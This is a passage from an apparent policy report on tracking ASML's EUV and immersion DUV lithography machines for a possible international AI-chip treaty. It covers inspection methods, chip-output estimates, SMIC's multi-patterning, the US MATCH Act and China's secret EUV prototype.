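No public finding has settled the dispute. By November the debate had moved to the MATCH Act, an American bill that would in effect stop ASML from selling new chipmaking machines to China or servicing those already there. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, thought the bill's chances had improved after a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips. On the public evidence, ASML is probably right that none of its complete EUV machines is in China. There is much less evidence about parts, because ASML's count covers only whole machines.

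### Why an EUV machine is hard to lose

ASML bases most of its case on the machine itself, which weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus, and contains about 100,000 components. ASML assembles every machine at its headquarters in Veldhoven, according to EDB's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*, so the starting location of each one is known. Each machine reaches the customer in pieces, on several cargo planes.

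ASML's engineers have to install and calibrate each EUV machine. The company says that nobody else can transport the machines, and that its own engineers handle the components it sends to customers' fabs. If a customer sold its machine to a secret buyer, the buyer would need people who could take it apart, pack it, and realign it in a new building. Some former ASML engineers might have the skills, but the job would require many people and a lot of specialised equipment, which is why the allegation about transport systems was worth making.

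An operating machine also sends data to ASML continuously. According to the internal presentation, the company could detect interruptions, connection problems and abnormal activity. If a fab in Taiwan unplugged a machine and shipped it abroad, ASML would see the data stop, and its local engineers would presumably ask why. The machine would also need regular servicing and parts, so a buyer who kept it hidden would have to do without ASML's help or get it by giving a false address.

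These safeguards work best for a machine in daily use. A retired machine doesn't send production data or need service visits, so a gap in either can't reveal a problem, and a module in a warehouse may never have been connected. The 26 retired machines therefore deserve more attention than their number suggests. ASML says none is in China, but to check this a government would need to know whether each one was intact, in storage or in pieces.

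The data connection may also let ASML switch machines off. Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, which relies on anonymous sources, reports that the two companies have ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invades Taiwan. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, ASML assured Dutch officials of this when they asked about the threat of an invasion. insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024) reports that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, suggested in September 2023 that an invader would find the machines out of order.

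Both companies declined to comment on the report, so it is unclear whether a machine cut off from ASML's network would keep running. A thief would gain little by disconnecting a machine that needs regular permission from ASML to operate, but could prevent a shutdown by disconnecting one that stops only when it receives a command. In either case, the switch would not help anyone find a hidden machine. If China ever bought EUV machines under an agreement, it would also have reason to object to the switch, because a Dutch company open to American pressure could shut down its fabs.

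ASML also learns about its other equipment by servicing it. Hundreds of its DUV machines are in China, and the company presumably learns something about where they are and how heavily they are used from its engineers' visits and from orders for spare parts. The MATCH Act would end this contact. The bill's supporters want to slow Chinese chipmaking, and it might well do so, but ASML would then know less about machines that a later agreement might require it to find.

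### Why a rival government might not take ASML's word

If the United States would not accept ASML's assurances in the June dispute, even though the Netherlands is a NATO ally, China could hardly be expected to accept them in a treaty on which its security depended.

Each side has grounds for suspicion. An American official might point out that ASML earns a great deal in China. Its DUV business there accounted for about a third of its revenue in 2025, according to The Economist, and Reiners puts China's share at around a fifth in late 2026. A Chinese official might worry that the United States could press ASML to leave a delivery to a secret American fab off the list. The United States already claims the right to restrict foreign products made with American technology.

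DutchNews describes ASML as having been left to prove a negative: that none of its EUV machines is in China. The company can partly avoid this by showing that it built exactly 340 machines and that all 340 are at known places outside China. Visitors can confirm where those machines are, but, as with declared fabs, their visits would not reveal an unrecorded 341st machine.

ASML's monitoring data would not settle the question for a rival government. ASML holds the logs, and outsiders can't easily tell a real log from a fake one. Even a real log shows mainly that a machine is running. The machine's network address suggests where it is, but an operator who controlled the building's connection could route the traffic through another location.

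American officials said their evidence was too sensitive to share, so ASML had nothing specific to rebut. The officials may have been right, since an intercepted message or a source inside a Chinese company would be worth protecting. With challenge inspections like those in MIRI's draft, the accusing government could name a building to search without publishing its source.

### Turning the company's list into evidence

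To begin verification, ASML would give the treaty's inspectors a list of every EUV machine it had built, with each machine's serial number, model, current site and major modules. Customers would separately declare the machines they held. The inspectors would compare the two lists, and any machine that appeared on only one would need an explanation. Chipmakers would probably object to rivals seeing a list that revealed their capacity, so the inspectors might have to keep the details confidential and report only the discrepancies.

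To check the total, inspectors stationed at Veldhoven could record each machine as it left. For machines built earlier, they could compare ASML's production records with those of its main suppliers. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors that focus the EUV light. If Zeiss had delivered 350 sets of mirrors and ASML had used 340 in machines, the other ten should be in stock, in use as replacements, or scrapped. Hiding a machine would then require help from Zeiss and probably several other suppliers.

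The inspectors would then have to visit every machine, because even one EUV machine is important and a sample could miss it. If one entry on a list of 340 were false, inspectors choosing machines at random would have to check 306 of them, or 90%, to have a 90% chance of finding it. But sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If ten entries were false, about 70 visits would give the same chance of finding at least one. A few companies own nearly all the machines and keep many of them in the same fabs, so visiting them all is less work than it sounds.

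After the first visit, seals could show whether anyone had moved a machine. An inspector might fix a numbered seal across the joints between the main modules and the frame, so that nobody could separate them without breaking it. But ASML's engineers open these machines often, so seals would have to go on parts that rarely need service, or the engineers would have to log each broken seal and have an inspector replace it. Cameras over the machine would help to monitor it until the seal was replaced. Without some such arrangement, inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge at every repair and have to identify the machine again.

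ASML's machines could provide a further check by using their data connection to send a signed message to the inspectors as well as to the company. A secret key inside a sealed module would sign each message, making it hard to forge. The message would confirm that the module was working, so the inspectors would have a reason to visit if one didn't arrive. The seal and camera would confirm the module's location.

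Retired machines need a different procedure, because a broken machine can still supply parts for another. The simplest solution is for inspectors to watch workers destroy the components that are hardest to replace, such as the mirrors. If the owner wants to keep them, the inspectors could seal them in storage and come back to check. A certificate from ASML that a machine was out of service would not be enough, since it would not show what happened to the mirrors afterwards.

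Inspectors need a separate balance for spare modules, like the chip balance, that counts the modules in declared machines and stores as present. Suppose six light sources, four wafer stages and one set of mirrors were unaccounted for. Those parts could complete at most one machine, because each machine needs all three. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the module that is hardest to obtain elsewhere. If they could account for every set of mirrors, missing light sources would be much less worrying, at least until somebody else learned to make the mirrors.

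Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build an EUV machine from spare or scrap parts. That is probably true for a small group using stolen parts, but a treaty should not rely on it, because a government might spend years collecting parts and make some of the missing ones itself. A module balance would cost little compared with the machines.

### What one missed machine could produce

How exact the record needs to be depends on how many chips one machine could make in a year:

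processors per year = wafers per hour × hours per year × availability ÷ EUV exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield

Each wafer passes through the EUV machine many times, once for each exposure, so the formula divides by the number of exposures. The estimate below uses the H100 because Nvidia has published the chip's size and TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-class process.

ASML specifies 160 wafers per hour for the NXE:3600D and 220 for the newer NXE:3800E, both at a dose of 30 millijoules of light energy per square centimetre. Many layers need a higher dose, and doubling it could nearly halve the speed, so the low case uses 80 wafers per hour.

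**Availability** is the share of time that the machine is ready to work. ASML's figures from around 2020 were roughly 85–90%. The low case assumes 50%, because a secret operator would have to run the machine without ASML's engineers.

**Exposures.** TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, according to the technology site AnandTech. The brokerage China Renaissance estimates that the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process uses it for about 25 layers. The high case assumes a simpler design that needs only ten EUV layers.

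**Dies per wafer.** An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, and about 60 fit on a 300 mm wafer.

**Yield** is the share of dies that work. A standard approximation is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. AnandTech reported about 0.1 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, which gives a yield of 44%. Nvidia can also sell many imperfect dies, because the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on the die. The middle case therefore assumes 50% and the high case 80%. The low case, 25%, corresponds to about 0.17 defects per square centimetre.

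| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 80 | 160 | 220 |
| Hours per year | 8,760 | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Availability | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Finished wafers per year | 14,000 | 85,000 | 173,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Processors per year | 210,000 | 2.6 million | 8.3 million |

The high end of the range is about 40 times the low end, but even the low figure is large. In the middle case, one missed machine could add about five times as many chips each year as the high end of Scher's range for how many would escape monitoring under the MIRI treaty. The 98.5% success rate that Plan A expects for existing chips would be far too low for EUV machines, because it would leave five of the 340 unaccounted for.

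All three results are upper limits for the processes they assume, because they treat the EUV machine as the only limit on production. The middle case seems high even for a well-run fab. If all 314 operating machines worked at that rate, with 14 exposures per wafer, they would finish about 2.2 million wafers a month, more than 13 times IDC's target figure for TSMC's whole 3 nm class. Other nodes and memory chips account for much of the difference, but some of it is probably due to machines running slower than their specifications or sitting idle for lack of work.

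A cheater could process more wafers by using EUV for fewer layers. TSMC's first EUV process, an improved version of its 7 nm node, used EUV for only about four layers. With that few layers, the machine in the middle case would serve three and a half times as many wafers, but the chips would be less dense and the fab would need more immersion DUV capacity to print the other layers.

A secret fab with one EUV machine would still need enough DUV machines and coating, etching and deposition tools to keep up with it, and production would stop whenever the EUV machine broke down. The finished dies would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so 2.6 million processors would need about 13 million stacks. The fab's owner would have to buy these from one of the few HBM makers or produce them in another hidden factory.

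## SMIC's advanced chips made without EUV machines

SMIC sold advanced 7 nm chips in 2022 that it had made without EUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. SMIC printed them with immersion DUV machines that ASML had legally sold to China. Huawei, SMIC's main customer, now depends on this method for its Ascend AI chips, so searching only for EUV machines would miss the plants that matter most in China.

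### How several exposures make one fine layer

The Rayleigh formula limits what a machine can print in one exposure, but a fab can build up a layer from several. At a k₁ of 0.28, close to the practical minimum, an immersion machine prints lines about 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps. Engineers describe this as a pitch of 80 nm, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The finest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a pitch of about 40 nm. The simplest way to get there is to split the pattern between two masks:

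1. The designers put every second line on mask A and the rest on mask B, so each mask has a pitch of 80 nm.
2. The fab coats the wafer with a hard film and photoresist, exposes mask A, and etches its lines into the film.
3. It strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, and aligns mask B so that its lines fall midway between the first set.
4. It exposes mask B and etches the second set of lines into the same film.
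5. A final etch transfers the combined pattern, now at a pitch of 40 nm, into the material underneath.

A small error in step 3 moves half the lines closer to their neighbours on one side. Chipmakers can avoid most of this risk with a self-aligned method. They print one set of temporary lines, deposit a thin film over them, and etch the film back until it remains only on the sides of each line. Removing the temporary lines leaves two thin walls for each one, which halves the pitch. The spacing depends on the thickness of the film, which is easier to control than the position of a mask. Repeating the process halves the pitch again. The result is a set of parallel lines, so the fab still needs extra, carefully aligned exposures to cut them into a circuit.

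The table compares EUV and immersion machines on a wiring layer with 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps. An EUV machine can print this layer in one exposure. Immersion machines need two exposures for the lines and perhaps two more for the cuts. The table assumes that each exposure lands within 2.5 nm of its target and that each pass through coating, exposure and etching ruins 1% of the dies. It spreads the price of a machine over five years at 85% availability, using $200 million for EUV and $67 million for immersion, the middle of the American Enterprise Institute's range. The $20 for the other steps in each pass is an illustrative round number.

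| | One EUV exposure | Two immersion exposures | Four immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography time per wafer | 23 seconds | 26 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Narrowest gap between lines | 20 nm | 15 nm | 15 nm |
| Lithography machine cost | $34 | $13 | $26 |
| Other steps | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| Total cost per wafer | $54 | $53 | $106 |
| Dies that survive this layer | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Dies that survive 12 such layers | 89% | 79% | 62% |

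An alignment error with one mask shifts all the lines together and leaves the gaps the same width, but with two masks, neighbouring lines can each be 2.5 nm out in opposite directions, which narrows a 20 nm gap to 15 nm and may cause a short circuit. On these assumptions, two immersion exposures cost no more than one EUV exposure because immersion machines are cheaper and faster. The extra expense comes with the third and fourth exposures, mostly because of the added etching and cleaning.

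The loss of dies is small for one layer but compounds over many. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that about a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures on immersion machines. TSMC or Samsung would lose money by working this way when they could buy EUV machines. SMIC can't buy them, and a government making chips in secret would probably care even less about the cost.

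### What SMIC makes, and how many

SMIC has kept improving the process since 2022. It uses the newest version, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor for Huawei's flagship phones. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that analysts who took one apart found that SMIC had again increased transistor density, but that the chip was much less efficient than foreign rivals. A teardown like this is good evidence of what a fab can do, since anyone can buy the phone and repeat the measurement, but it gives little idea of how many chips the fab makes.

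Lee places N+3 in the 7 nm class. The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC is developing a 5 nm process that costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. The two descriptions may partly overlap, because companies name their nodes loosely. At a 20% yield, a working die from SMIC would cost about 3.6 times as much as one from TSMC, if the extra cost applies to each wafer and TSMC would get a 50% yield from the same design.

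The 20% yield is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the die. If it refers to a die as large as an H100's, the same approximation as before, e^(−AD), implies about 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and a phone processor of 120 square millimetres would have a yield of 79%. If the 20% instead refers to that phone processor, only about one H100-sized die in 50,000 would be free of defects, and Huawei could not make AI chips on the process without designing them to tolerate many faults.

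Estimates of capacity differ even more. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute calculates that Chinese firms bought about 90 of them. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, each machine could make 2.4 million exposures a year. The institute concludes that these 90 machines alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, which seems optimistic. If each wafer needed about 100 exposures and immersion machines did them all, the 90 machines would finish about 2.2 million wafers a year. Using older machines for the coarser layers would raise that total, while repairs and idle time would lower it.

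Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield between 20% and 50%, SMIC would have to process between 53,000 and 133,000 wafers, which would take three to seven immersion machines at 85% availability. The machines purchased in one year could theoretically process 16 to 40 times as many wafers as Huawei's target requires.

Industry reports nevertheless describe a shortage of capacity at SMIC. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this shortage a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than China's ability to design them. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC is the country's only 7 nm-class foundry and ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, and most of its wafers carry older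 kinds of chip.

Both accounts could be right. Most of the immersion machines probably print memory and ordinary logic chips in other fabs, and SMIC may have too few etching or inspection tools to use more of them on 7 nm wafers. The explanation matters for an agreement because a shortage of other tools would take time to fix, while a government could move machines from car chips to AI chips fairly quickly.

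Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but made most of them with dies from a stockpile that TSMC had produced, so its shipments are a poor measure of SMIC's output. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package, so the target of 1.6 million dies could mean anywhere from 800,000 to 1.6 million accelerators, or fewer if memory runs short.

### Tracking machines that have ordinary uses

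More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to the 340 EUV machines that ASML has built. Any EUV machine in China would break the export ban, but Chinese fabs routinely use immersion DUV machines to make memory and chips for phones and cars, so inspectors would have to establish what each one was printing.

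Inspectors would first need a better count of Chinese manufacturers' immersion machines. IO+ reports that these manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At $67 million each, that would be about 195 immersion machines, but the total may include cheaper models that work without water. ASML's records could show how many of its own machines were immersion models. Inspectors would need separate records from Nikon and from Aishengna, the Chinese company that began making immersion machines in 2026.

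Small errors would matter because the three to seven machines that could meet Huawei's 2026 target are only 1–2% of 300. If seven machines were printing banned chips, inspectors who visited 84 of the 300 at random would have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of them. They might still learn nothing, because the fab could load an ordinary wafer before they arrived. They would also have to check masks, stored wafers and past records.

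Knowing which model of immersion lithography machine a fab uses only slightly narrows the search for advanced chip production. ASML's NXT:1980 series, the oldest immersion machines still widely on sale, can reach 7–10 nm with multi-patterning, according to Asia Times. SMIC widely uses the newer NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E on its 7 nm lines, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Newer models align exposures more accurately, which improves yield, but a fab with older machines may still make advanced chips. Export licences are also an incomplete guide because Dutch rules cover only the more advanced immersion machines, as van Gerven (2026) notes in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

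Knowing where a lithography machine is located is more useful if inspectors can also see the equipment around it. Each extra exposure in multi-patterning needs its own coating, etching and cleaning, so a fab that uses this technique has more of those tools for each lithography machine. It also orders more masks for each chip design. If a plant claimed to make 28 nm chips but had twice the usual number of etching tools, inspectors would have reason to ask whether it might be making more advanced chips. An address alone could mislead them, particularly where companies move wafers between connected buildings, as SMIC reportedly does.

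Upgrades can make a machine more capable than its model name indicates. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Chinese firms legally imported machines and then improved them to make more advanced chips. An owner might fit a better wafer stage or alignment sensor, or change the software that corrects errors between exposures. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools.

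Second-hand sales make machines and parts harder to track. ASML's sales ledger records the first buyer, so if a fab in another country later sold its machine to a Chinese dealer, the ledger could still list that fab as the owner. Inspectors would need resale records and, as with EUV machines, a list of major modules. They should also measure a machine's alignment accuracy instead of relying on its nameplate. An order for more accurate alignment parts would be a clue that a fab is using several exposures per layer, because a fab that prints each layer in one exposure can tolerate larger errors.

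### What service records could show

Service records come closest to showing what a machine does. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At that rate, 300 machines would need around 600 visits a year. An engineer can see a machine's location, its workload and which modules it contains.

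Inspectors could use a count of exposures to draw up a balance much like the one for chips. Suppose a fab with ten immersion machines declares that it makes only 28 nm chips, which need 20 immersion exposures per wafer. In one year it ships 500,000 wafers, which account for 10 million exposures, but the machines have logged 15 million. Test wafers and reprinted layers would explain some of the difference, but the 5 million extra exposures would be enough for 50,000 wafers of 7 nm chips at 100 exposures per wafer. With a 50% yield, those wafers would provide 1.5 million AI dies, almost as many as Huawei's target for 2026.

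The operator might alter the log, so inspectors would want a second measure. Parts of the light source wear out after a certain number of pulses, so the rate at which a fab replaces them roughly indicates how much it prints. Cymer, a Californian company owned by ASML, makes the light sources for ASML's machines, so the two sets of records are easy to combine but not independent.

ASML's engineers already visit the fabs, and the fabs want the visits to continue, which would be a useful starting point for negotiators. The visits are not an inspection system at present. The engineers come as contractors and have commercial reasons to keep a customer's secrets, and a fab can limit which rooms they enter.

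### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act could end these visits. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it in April 2026 with bipartisan support. As introduced, the US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require licences for exporting or servicing key chipmaking equipment anywhere in China, with a policy of refusing them. This equipment would include all immersion DUV machines, however accurate their alignment. Fabs that foreign companies already owned and operated in China would be exempt.

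The bill would set stricter rules for plants that make advanced chips, and for any plant that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or control. Exporters would be barred from sending these plants any item that American rules cover or could be extended to cover, and officials would refuse licences to service such items there. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

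The Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to any of their machines containing any American content. The law would expire after five years.

A less noticed provision would help find fabs by requiring American officials to send Congress an annual list of the equipment and facilities the law covers and the companies that own or operate them. Officials would need good information about China's advanced fabs to compile this list, but the servicing ban would remove one potential source of it.

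The sponsors soon softened the bill. A version from 16 April kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines, Freifeld reported for Reuters that day. According to Tom's Hardware, this version dropped a ban on a type of etching equipment and relaxed the automatic presumption against licences for servicing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In June, Baumgartner filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would set a presumption of denial for exports to key plants but only require a licence for servicing, so officials could still let ASML's engineers in.

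On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill with a softened MATCH Act in it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the softened act would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. Earlier that day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal too broad and expected that it might slip to the following year. Its inclusion in the House text makes a delay less likely, but the bill was not yet law.

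### Whether to cut off service

Supporters of the bill argue that controlling sales does little about the machines already in China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, thinks that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The American Enterprise Institute warns that they could run indefinitely if maintained. Supporters also want countrywide rules because restrictions on named companies are easy to evade. Republican senator Pete Ricketts said in a statement published by Senate Democrats that Beijing uses front companies to get around them.

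The argument about evasion is strong. A countrywide ban on immersion machines would also help anyone looking for fabs, because any newly imported machine would be suspicious in itself, as an EUV machine is now. Only machines delivered before the ban or made in China would need the harder checks on how they are used.

The claim about obsolescence is less convincing for AI chips. If three to seven machines can meet Huawei's current target, SMIC could lose most of its fleet and still print Ascend dies by taking parts from idle machines and assigning the best machines to its 7 nm lines. Makers of ordinary chips would suffer first. AI production would still be affected, because alignment would probably get worse without ASML's engineers and reduce yields. The much larger expansion that 15 competing chip designers want would be harder to sustain.

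ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). He has an interest in saying so, since IO+ puts ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and its total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway.

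Aishengna's progress gives some support to both sides of the debate over Baumgartner's bill. The company began production only three months after he introduced it, so China must have been working towards its own machines long before. But Aishengna expects to make only about 25 machines by the end of 2027, while China bought 90 or so from ASML in 2024 alone. Chinese fabs would have a much stronger reason to use unproven domestic machines if they could no longer buy or maintain foreign ones. Critics cited by IO+ add that the fabs might also take apart and copy the foreign machines they already have.

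The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision, and would do so even if the controls worked perfectly. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, planned another trip to Washington in December to argue against the bill. The objection matters in practice because any later tracking system would need Dutch cooperation to obtain ASML's records. ASML could also face penalties in Beijing, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

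Stopping service would also mean losing information about the machines, which gets less attention in this debate. Fabs would move modules between machines and hire local repair companies, and ASML's list of machines would become less accurate every month. After five years, when the law was due to expire, inspectors might have serial numbers for 300 machines and little idea which still worked. To find out, they would have to visit every site, including sites ASML had never known about.

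How much this matters depends on whether an agreement is likely. If the United States expects none and wants to slow China's chipmaking for a few years, it may be reasonable to give up an unreliable source of information about the fabs. If it hopes for an agreement like MIRI's treaty or Plan A, maintenance is more valuable as something to offer. Threatening to withdraw maintenance gives a fab a reason to cooperate, but the United States can no longer make that threat once maintenance has stopped.

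If repairs required a licence but applications were not automatically refused, as in the June amendment, officials could let ASML repair a machine on condition that the company reported the machine's serial number, location, main modules and exposure count after each visit. A fab that refused these terms would lose access to ASML's engineers, and inspectors would know to look there. The arrangement would work best while Chinese fabs had no other source of machines and repairs, but it would give them one more reason to buy from Aishengna, whose customers do not need ASML's engineers.

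## The secret EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A list of ASML's machines can lead inspectors to every fab with an EUV machine only while no one else builds them. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Even an accurate record of ASML's machines would not have helped inspectors discover this prototype.

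### What Reuters reported

The team finished the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. After failing to make it as compact as ASML's machines, they built it many times larger, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor.

Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering, working out the design by studying existing machines and parts. Some had recently retired, so they knew the technology and faced fewer professional constraints. China recruited them through a national drive, begun in 2019, to hire chip experts working abroad. The drive offered them signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000).

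One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, and keeps its own teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing.

The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, while a camera films each desk. If that is right, some EUV parts have reached China, presumably through third parties, since ASML says it never shipped any there. An intelligence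 agency that noticed such parts might suspect that China had a complete ASML machine, but there is no public evidence that this explains the American allegation of June 2026.

The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Most of this account depends on two unnamed people, although other sources and public records support parts of it. *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* (van Gerven, 2025) says it is generous to call the machine a prototype scanner. According to Asia Times, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the use of unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed. *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing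 its own EUV lithography. The programme is therefore real, but outsiders still have little evidence of how well the Shenzhen machine works.

### Which parts inspectors could track

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma (a very hot gas of charged particles) that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, and more mirrors direct it onto the mask and then onto the wafer. Moving stages carry the mask and wafer, and sensors measure their positions so each layer lines up with the one below. This all happens in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light.

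ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, but only a few make the parts that are hardest to replace. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese article on the industry, identifies the main suppliers of the light source, mirrors and vacuum system. Nikon and Canon do not sell EUV machines, but they make stages and sensors for their own DUV machines.

| Subsystem | Established makers | Value for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Trumpf | High for copies of ASML's design, low for other designs |
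| Tin droplets and plasma control | Cymer, owned by ASML | High, because the equipment has few other uses |
| Mirrors, including the collector | Zeiss | Highest, because they are slow to make and hard to replace |
| Vacuum system | Edwards, Pfeiffer, MKS | Low, because many industries use similar equipment |
| Stages | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Moderate, because DUV machines contain similar parts |
| Measurement | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Moderate, for the same reason |

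Mirrors are the best place to start. Zeiss takes months to make them, and Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's poor performance largely on the difficulty of getting optics comparable to Zeiss's. Small flaws add up because the light bounces off many surfaces. If each of 11 surfaces reflects 70% of the light, about 2% reaches the wafer. At 65%, less than 1% does, and the machine prints at less than half the speed.

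Zeiss's EUV business supplies only ASML, but an exclusive contract does not guarantee that the parts stay with ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's leading domestic DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. Inspectors counting Zeiss's mirrors would therefore have to track them through repairs and resale. They would also need to monitor the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which helped get the prototype's optics working. Once Changchun can make good mirrors in quantity, inspectors will no longer be able to use Zeiss's records to estimate the maximum number of machines China can build.

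Lasers are a less reliable sign of an EUV project because there is more than one way to make EUV light. Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser for ASML weighs over 17 tonnes and would be difficult to obtain unnoticed. But Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist who now leads a light-source team in China, uses a solid-state laser, a type already common in Chinese industry. Asia Times reports that his team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the 5.5% needed for commercial use. No public evidence connects Lin to the Shenzhen laboratory, but his work shows that someone could build a light source without buying anything from Trumpf.

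### From a beam of light to a working fab

In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source. Its staff estimated that 90% of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) found a Langdao product listed at more than 15 watts of EUV output and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but could not confirm that it was the model on display. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles to production.

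Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, did not know where in the system Langdao had measured the 15 watts. Some light is lost at the collector, so if the measurement was taken at the plasma, less than 15 watts would be available for printing. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn suspected that China was partly trying to persuade the United States to lift export controls. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that such announcements can also attract funding.

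Langdao's machine is a poor guide to the limits of Chinese research. Chinese media report that a team at Harbin Institute of Technology has produced about 100 watts of EUV light with a different method, which adds an electrical discharge to the laser. Some analysts think this method will be hard to scale up. ASML's production machines deliver around 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

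How fast a machine can print depends largely on the power of its light source. ASML's 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour in 2018. The table scales that rate in proportion to power, on the assumption that the rest of the machine works as well as ASML's did. For each machine, it uses 50% availability, 14 EUV exposures per wafer, 60 H100-sized dies per wafer and a 25% yield.

| Light source | Wafers per hour | Finished wafers per year | Processors per year |
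|---|---|---|---|
| 15 watts, Langdao's listed minimum | 7.5 | 2,300 | 35,000 |
| 100 watts, reported at Harbin | 50 | 16,000 | 235,000 |
| 250 watts, ASML in 2018 | 125 | 39,000 | 590,000 |

A 15-watt machine would not be commercially viable, but a secret government project might accept the cost. An output of 35,000 processors a year is more than three times the low end of Scher's range for unmonitored chips under MIRI's treaty.

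The Shenzhen prototype is some way from producing even that many. Generating EUV light tests only one subsystem. Printing a working chip also requires mirrors that form a sharp image, stages that align dozens of layers, and coating, etching and other fab equipment. A working chip would prove that the machine can print, but it might be one good die among hundreds of failures.

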